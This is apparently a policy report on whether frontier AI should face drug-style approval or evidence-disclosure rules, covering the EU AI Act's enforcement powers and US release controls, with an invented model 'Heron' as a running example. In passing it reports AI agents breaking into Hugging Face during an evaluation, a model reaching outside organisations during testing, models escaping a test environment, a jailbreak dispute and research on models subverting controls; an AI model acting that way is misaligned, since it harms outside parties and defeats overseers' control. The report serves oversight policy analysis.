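Carpenter and Ezell listed the conditions that make drug approval workable and found that frontier AI does not yet meet several of them. They added that this does not prove AI approval impossible. How much these mismatches matter depends on whether the regulator wants to rule on a model or obtain evidence about it.

An approved drug remains the same molecule, but an AI model can change after release. A customer might train Heron further on its own data or connect it to software that operates laboratory equipment, and either change could affect how dangerous the model is. The regulator has to decide which changes create a new product that needs approval. Including too many would delay routine updates, while including too few would let dangerous variants avoid review. Such changes also make it harder to pool experience across users, as the FDA can when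 thousands of patients take identical pills. These problems make approval clumsy but not unworkable, and drug regulators already require permission for major manufacturing changes but only a report for minor ones. A regulator that only wants evidence has an easier task, because it can require a short report on each substantial change without delaying the change. Neither kind of regulator will learn much about variants made by customers who run no tests.

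The lack of agreed trial endpoints is a more serious problem for approval. Toxicologists know how to measure liver damage and estimate how often a drug will cause it. Nobody has an accepted way to convert the result of Heron's April trial into the probability of a biological attack, or to decide how much help to a novice is too much. A regulator must then either refuse nearly everything or approve on weak grounds. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that certification would then give "at most a false sense of security".

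That is a good argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but the results are still worth collecting. Even an inconclusive trial is informative, and a regulator that received results from similar trials by every developer could begin to work out which results predict harm. Drug regulation evolved in roughly this way. Carpenter and Ezell note that the first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials inspect and remove products already on sale but not block new ones, and that later approval standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics.

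A check at the point of release can't prevent harm that a model causes before it is sold. A failed drug can be stored fairly safely, but an unreleased model can be stolen, or can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was hoping to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing still holds. A regulator that first sees evidence just before release would be too late to prevent this kind of harm. Checks during training would solve this, but the rule would then govern development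 rather than sales, and a country that only buys models will struggle to enforce it.

A frontier model may also cause harms that nobody has specified. Developers often rely on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial supervisors' stress tests. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors tested the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but not against a severe enough fall in house prices. Approval cannot guarantee safety against a danger that no one imagined, but drug approval has the same limit and few people consider it worthless.

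Drug regulation shows why a regulator seeking evidence shouldn't rely on a fixed list of tests. An FDA statistician with patient-level data can look for a side effect missing from the company's report. The nearest equivalents for AI are complete test records, access to the model and the right to ask for a new experiment.

### Delay, favouritism and free speech

The comparison with drugs became a political issue in the United States in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering whether advanced models should be "proven safe" before release. The White House soon softened the idea, but critics had already begun to respond.

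Critics' strongest argument about delay comes from the FDA's own record. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that the agency first approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve for high blood pressure until years later. By some estimates, delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of American deaths a year. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug, but rarely for the deaths of people who never received a useful one, so they always have a reason to be slow. Delaying a general-purpose model would hold back medicine, cybersecurity and much else at once.

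The essay compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months a model typically stays current. This overstates the problem, because most of those years are spent on discovery and trials rather than the FDA's review. A customer waiting for Heron can also usually use the previous model, while a heart patient in 1966 may have had no good substitute. But the FDA's ten-month review alone would take up most of a model's commercial life. An AI regulator would need to decide within weeks, and few governments have the staff for that.

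The essay and AEI both add that large companies can afford compliance departments and start-ups can't. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers all AI models, but a weak one to a rule that covers only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Political favouritism is harder to prevent through design. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro's paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. Castro points to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could have delayed all of Anthropic's new models. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, similarly argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions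 on other matters, including what a model may output.

In June 2026, the US government's use of export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model worldwide. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, complained that outsiders did not know what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes FDA-style approval but considers this informal system worse, because a statute would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. The article ends by asking Congress for a law. Its main objection is therefore to official discretion, and a disclosure rule needs much less of that than an approval rule does, because a developer that has filed the required evidence can go ahead. The difference shrinks if officials may declare a filing incomplete. Frances Kelsey kept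 thalidomide off the American market this way, under a law that gave the FDA no formal power of approval.

The constitutional objection is specific to the United States. Under the First Amendment, courts strongly disfavour prior restraint, a rule that forbids people to express something until the government permits it. Castro argues that AI models resemble publishing more than pharmaceuticals, and that American law normally punishes harmful speech afterwards rather than screening it beforehand. A federal appeals panel gave this argument some support in 1999, when it held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint, although the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never issued another. But the Supreme Court accepted in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a state could review films before their release if it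 decided quickly and had to justify any ban promptly in court. An approval law for AI would probably need similar safeguards, and courts might still strike it down.

A duty to give a regulator the April trial results in confidence is much less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Heron's developer would still be free to publish what it likes once it has filed, and American courts are more tolerant of rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their products. The Cato Institute sees a subtler danger in proposed federal legislation, where disclosure duties, "voluntary" standards and zealous auditors could together push developers to restrict lawful speech by their models. It suggests keeping the rules neutral about content and limiting them to a short list of catastrophic harms. Such rules could require biological test results but not reports on a model's political opinions.

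### The case for a legal duty

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, draws a different conclusion from the Fable episode than Londoño does. Sexton argues that the US government already has a veto in practice, so it should exercise that veto through a compulsory process with evidence and published reasoning. Developers can submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, but they can withdraw at any time. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year.

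The memo makes some concessions to critics. Decisions to block a model would expire after a time and be as reversible as possible, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure could use a new model before the public. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors might vet the models. CAISI could consult classified information more easily but would answer to the White House. Private auditors would be further from politics, but the companies they audit would pay them. Sexton leaves the problem of endpoints unresolved by not saying which test results should count as failing.

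*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, largely avoids that problem by separating reporting from release. It covers developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would report to the government on how far they have automated their research with AI, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. The reports would include auditable figures, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous AI work and the share of the results that a human checks.

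Most of this would stay confidential, but the public would get an annual summary. Government examiners would also test models and inspect safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises large banks. Developers would not need permission for each release. In an emergency, the government could halt a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court, a limit similar to the safeguards in the film case.

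Because ARI requires the reports on a fixed schedule, a developer that released nothing for a year would still have to file them. The plan therefore covers harm that occurs before a model is sold, which an approval requirement at release would miss. It works only because the companies are based in the United States. A country where they only sell their models could demand the same reports only as a condition of market access.

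### Whether voluntary access is enough

By late 2026 some developers were giving outsiders more access than most legislators had asked for. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

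Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets independent evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions, and began in October with six METR staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto the evaluators' publications, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

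The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but had less than doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the company's private report, which METR could read. In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but it sounded more certain than the evidence justified, and outsiders could not have known this without the private report.

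In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list in general terms what was missing. That is considerably better than silence, but readers still have to take METR's word for how the evidence supports the conclusions.

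OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The six have agreed limits on what they can see, which they may explain publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

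OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* because OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

The gap between the pledge and the pilot is probably the best evidence against relying on goodwill. A company that sets the terms of its own inspection can narrow them without breaking any law. Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and METR has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank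 cannot remove its examiners, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 of them in 2022, by Carpenter and Ezell's count.

A legal condition could stop a developer from withdrawing evaluators' access when findings are unfavorable, and it would cover developers that volunteer nothing. It could also require developers to give a government the unredacted evidence. Anthropic said it made its redactions because of the risk from competitors, and a regulator bound to secrecy could read the redacted material without creating that risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. METR can publish an alarming report about a model, but it has no power to delay the model's release.

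Voluntary access has advantages that a law could easily lose. METR's staff see work in progress, and they publish, so foreign governments and international panels can read at least their conclusions. Those readers might learn nothing from a confidential dossier. Developers that now answer open-ended questions might also start disclosing only the minimum the law requires. A law could keep much of the present arrangement by requiring every large developer to admit qualified assessors, guaranteeing their right to publish, and giving the regulator full copies of their reports.

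### Whether compulsion would discourage testing

Developers might respond to a legal duty to disclose evidence by running fewer tests or keeping fewer records. Requiring regulatory approval discourages this, but only until the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

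The danger is greater under a rule that covers only existing evidence. AI tests are also easier to hide than drug trials, because an engineer can test a model in an afternoon and keep no notes, while a trial needs hospitals, patients and an ethics committee. Carpenter and Ezell say developers may already leave some internal testing undocumented.

ARI proposes to penalise developers that fail to keep the required records or knowingly make false statements, but never to penalise a truthful disclosure alone. This should work fairly well for figures that a company generates in the ordinary course of business, such as its use of computing power. It gives developers less reassurance about running an experiment that might produce frightening results, because a truthful report could still lead to an inspection, stricter reporting or an emergency order, and the plan gives no immunity from lawsuits.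 Heron's developer would therefore have a sound legal reason not to run the April trial unless the rules required it.

Naming the most important tests in the rules removes that choice, but companies will then put their effort into the tests that count towards release and may stop looking for dangers the regulator has not thought of. An official has little chance of noticing this from a filing that is complete and on time. It might be noticed by an assessor who works beside the developer's researchers and knows which experiments they used to run.

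## What evidence can the European Union demand from AI developers?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand evidence about any general-purpose AI model sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based. Developers don't need approval to sell these models, but they must report a few things without being asked, keep detailed records and give the Commission those records on request.

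These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, developers of models already on sale by August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office does most of the daily work of supervising these developers, while the Commission itself takes the formal decisions.

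### What developers must record and report

Article 53 of the Act covers general-purpose models of every size. Each developer must document how it trained and tested its model, and give this technical documentation to the AI Office on request. The documentation includes the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the computing power used and the test results. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the summary has to be public. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this article.

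Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A separate article requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be long before training ends.

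The testing duty makes it harder for a developer to avoid unfavorable evidence by not testing. Heron's developer could not easily excuse a lack of evidence by saying it had never run the April trial, because failing to test for biological risks could itself break Article 55. But the Act doesn't name particular tests, so the developer might still dispute whether the state of the art required that trial.

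### The model report

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign its safety and security chapter promise to send the AI Office a model report, the nearest European equivalent to a drug company's dossier.

In its report on Heron, the developer would describe how it built the model and how it expects people to use it. It would explain why it considered the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it left and what could invalidate that judgement. It would also include the methods and results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Officials who saw only an average score could miss the one answer that got a novice past the hardest step. Five samples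 are unlikely to include that answer, but officials can ask for more. The developer would also attach any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explain why no outsider had tested Heron.

The report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the developer sends its justification for the release on time and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Officials may therefore read the full report only after Europeans have started using the model. The developer must update the report if its justification weakens and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models.

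A signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office should therefore be able to read some evidence of the kind that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment, though the public gets a summary at most.

The Code also sets deadlines for the incident reports the Act requires. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

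Developers can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but the Act still binds them and they must show that they comply in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites guidelines in which the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more requests, in greater detail. Signing is therefore partly a trade, in which a developer agrees to a standard filing and hopes for fewer unexpected requests. A non-signatory has not promised to send a model report, so the Commission may have to request the same evidence piece by piece.

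### Demanding documents and testing the model

The Commission's first compulsory power, under Article 91, is to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

The Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send such a request on its behalf. The Commission may decline, but neither the United Nations panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* has any comparable way to obtain a company's files.

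Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Developers can disclose only what they know, and this power partly solves that problem because the AI Office can run tests the developer never thought of.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the European Commission to demand that a developer provide a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, which would let them look for signs of dishonesty that do not appear in its answers. Their access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees.

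An evaluator could use this access to repeat the April trial of Heron with the safeguards switched off. With an ordinary customer's account, the evaluator would see only how often Heron refused. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. A test of an AI agent can require thousands of long runs, so a developer could obstruct it by keeping the usual limits on use.

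The Commission may order the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as confidentiality and the integrity of the test require. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Without the logs, however, the developer would find it harder to detect an evaluator who misused their access or an intruder who had stolen the evaluator's password.

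### Choosing outside experts and keeping secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

Before appointing an expert, officials must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. These links do not automatically disqualify an expert, but they could complicate the appointment of METR or Apollo Research, which have gained much of their experience of frontier models through agreements with developers. A developer can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment.

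Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures that the Commission has assessed in advance. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose security lapses. Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also secure the data they collect and, under the same article, delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion reduces the damage from a future leak, but it might also prevent the AI Office from keeping old test results to learn which ones predict harm.

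A developer's evidence can still reach people outside the Commission in two ways. If the Commission uses it in a case against a rival, the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents but may not show them to the rival's own staff, though the Commission can refuse this access in exceptional cases. *Article 78* also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate secrecy. The clause covers "regulatory authorities", so it doesn't obviously allow the Commission to send a model report to an international scientific panel.

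### Penalties for refusing

Article 101 sets a single ceiling for fines: 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies when a developer intentionally or negligently

- breaks its duties under the Act,
- ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly,
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or
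- denies evaluators access to the model.

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling on fines for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. The Act uses those figures elsewhere, for companies that mislead national authorities. If the ceiling were lower for withholding, a developer with damaging test results could save money by hiding them.

Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company of Alphabet's size. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally accumulate until a company complies, but sets no rate for them. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years, so a developer can't expect to escape a fine by answering slowly.

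Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be liable for the full fine, but a rich developer could, in principle, pay it and go on selling for a while.

The July regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. No court has decided whether the Act allows such orders. A developer would probably argue that it doesn't, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 101 requires it to write detailed rules for these proceedings.

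### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission planned to try informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before using its formal powers, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It soon used the formal powers as well. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

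*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than 30 developers received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had avoided the informal talks or had not published a summary of their training data. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the safety questions covered how developers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

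Those questions are mainly about a company's practices. In October, the AI Office then sent requests about particular events. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

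According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has asked the two companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a question that a filing form drafted in 2024 would probably not have included.

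OpenAI's models had also escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reported that the Commission had admitted OpenAI did not submit the incident report the Act required. When a developer fails to report an incident, officials have to learn of it from a whistleblower or a journalist. The AI Office's confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers may help.

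The Commission has become more willing to threaten to remove models from the market. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that might open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the Commission's more cautious public statement that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing, and the companies may argue that it does not.

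So far, the Commission has used its weakest compulsory power widely and has not publicly reported using its stronger ones against either company. It has not published the replies, so the public cannot tell how much they revealed. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, wrote in September that information requests are necessary but "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

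### Who will read the evidence

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. These figures come from a parliamentary answer cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The answer was given before the enforcement powers began, when Anthropic's Mythos model had raised doubts about the EU's technical capacity.

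The forty specialists in the AI Office's safety unit can read model reports and write good questions, but they will struggle to check the answers from more than 30 developers. Anthropic let in six METR staff to examine the company. If the AI Office assigned six people to each company, seven companies would occupy roughly the whole unit. The Office also enforces other parts of the Act, including transparency rules for chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model. The EU's cybersecurity agency gives it some help.

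Outside experts could help the AI Office. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing, and can draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Most of the panel's members presumably also have other jobs. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss non-profit, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

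The AI Office could end up like the EMA, which long had the power to demand raw trial data but not the staff or software to use them. The Office would have a right to the weights of every frontier model in Europe but only enough staff to examine two or three a year. Even so few examinations could deter developers from sending false reports, provided they can't predict whom the Office will examine. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about test results and computing power, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

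### From a request to removal

Suppose Heron's developer has signed the Code and releases the model in the EU on 1 June. Its model report mentions the April trial but omits the detailed results. In September, the AI Office sees a news report about a misuse attempt. The dates below are invented, and real cases could take much longer.

| When | What the Commission does | How the developer can contest it |
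|---|---|---|
| September | Requests the full results of all biological tests within two weeks, under Article 91 | Asks for more time, with reasons; or refuses and argues, when it faces a fine, that the request was unnecessary |
| October | Finds the answer incomplete, consults the AI Board and demands access to Heron without its safeguards, under Article 92 | Objects to the choice of experts; asks the EU's General Court to annul the decision |
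| December | Receives the experts' finding that Heron helps novices, and opens a dialogue about safeguards | Disputes the experts' method; or offers stronger safeguards, which the Commission can make binding and so end the case |
| January | Rejects the offer as inadequate and requests that the developer withdraw Heron, under Article 93 | Responds before the request becomes final; then goes to court |
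| From February | If Heron is still on sale, opens proceedings for a fine and sends its preliminary findings, under Article 101 | Replies within the time allowed, at least 21 days, in up to 50 pages; later asks the court to cancel or reduce the fine |

In January the developer would normally have at least ten working days to respond. This right comes from a general EU law on product safety checks, which the AI Act extends to these developers (recital reproduced by Springlex, 2024). The developer can challenge a decision in court, but must obey it while the case continues unless it persuades a judge to suspend it. If the developer appeals against the fine, the court can increase it.

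Heron stays on sale for at least seven months under this procedure, and the developer can prolong that by cooperating slowly and making offers that are nearly good enough. If the September attempt had come close to succeeding and the incomplete report looked like a breach of the Act, the Commission could use interim measures to order Heron off the market within days. The developer could still sue, but it would lose European sales while it waited for a ruling, which would give it a strong reason to hand over the April results.

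## How do the United States and China control the release of models?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments have direct jurisdiction over them, which the European Commission lacks. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to leading models from two companies, although no federal law had required either company to submit evidence first. China does require companies to submit evidence first, and hundreds of services have gone through the process, but the requirement mainly concerns what a chatbot may tell the public.

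### The American voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Partly in response, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of cyber capabilities. Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

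Developers can decline to take part. One clause of the order rules out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The imaginary model Heron might never enter this review, because its known danger is biological. If Heron were no better at hacking than older models, the NSA would have no reason to designate it, and the developer could keep the April trial private. Even when a model is covered, the order offers officials access to the model but not to the developer's records. They can run their own tests, but have to ask separately for earlier results or details of the training data.

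The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may face such questions. It also warns that major developers may stay out, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that attackers may target the model details that agencies collect. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a Commerce Department agency access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for a public account of the tests.

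### The June directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

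Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The method essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a report that it believed had prompted the directive and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, though the senators also wrote of a concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

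Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a process "grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all releases. That is a good argument if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believed. Outsiders could not tell whether it was, because they had seen neither the government's evidence nor the standard it applied.

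In the weeks before Fable's launch, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. The US government still apparently learned of the disputed weakness only after the launch. Officials with early access can find some problems, but a large population of users will often find others.

The Commerce Department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, two House members from each party asked for the legal authority, technical evaluations and evidentiary thresholds behind the decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They wanted an answer by 26 June. In August the five senators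 were still asking what standards applied and how a company could rebut the government's findings. They also asked how officials would protect confidential business information and what authority officials had to make a developer change a model.

### From GPT-5.6 to compulsory-sounding audits

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the US government's request, it instead released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both OpenAI's announcement and the Axios report.

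The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Developers that take part presumably know the terms, but their customers, their foreign regulators and most members of Congress do not.

By December the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had given frontier developers until the 31st to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has passed no law requiring these audits, so the deadline probably rests on the same informal pressure that delayed GPT-5.6.

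An auditor could learn things that a month of testing would miss, such as whether a developer ignored its own staff's warnings. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor may choose a lenient one. The government will also learn little from the audits unless officials receive the full reports.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps form a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its best evidence is that OpenAI gave up a planned launch because officials asked it to, and waited for them to agree to a wider one. This happened two weeks after OpenAI saw a competitor lose its newest models overnight. Hashim and colleagues seem to share this view, since they describe a Senate bill that would require approval for each release as formalising the administration's current approach.

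However, the American government's power is still closer to an informal veto, which it can use before or after release, than to a power of approval. No American law made it illegal to release GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 without government permission. The think tank also bases its case on only two episodes, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

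The American arrangement is worse for anyone who wants evidence. A licensing agency has to tell companies what to submit and keep a record of its decision. The US government held up two companies' products in June without requiring a dossier from either. Officials got access to Fable for testing, a preview of GPT-5.6's capabilities and OpenAI's plans, and whatever the companies offered in private talks. The executive order calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk, but the framework that should contain them is secret. Foreign regulators and international panels gained no right to see any of this material.

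California's law is closer to an ordinary filing rule. Under Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

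Heron's developer would therefore have to give Californians some information about biological risk before the June launch. It could still redact the details of the April trial to protect public safety or trade secrets. The law gives state officials no general right to test Heron themselves.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier models. Each would set up a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

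| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Private organisations with government licences | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What officials receive | Developers' risk reports and the private assessors' findings | Evidence for a decision on each advanced model | Direct access to models before internal or external use |
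| Power to block release | Temporary emergency orders | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
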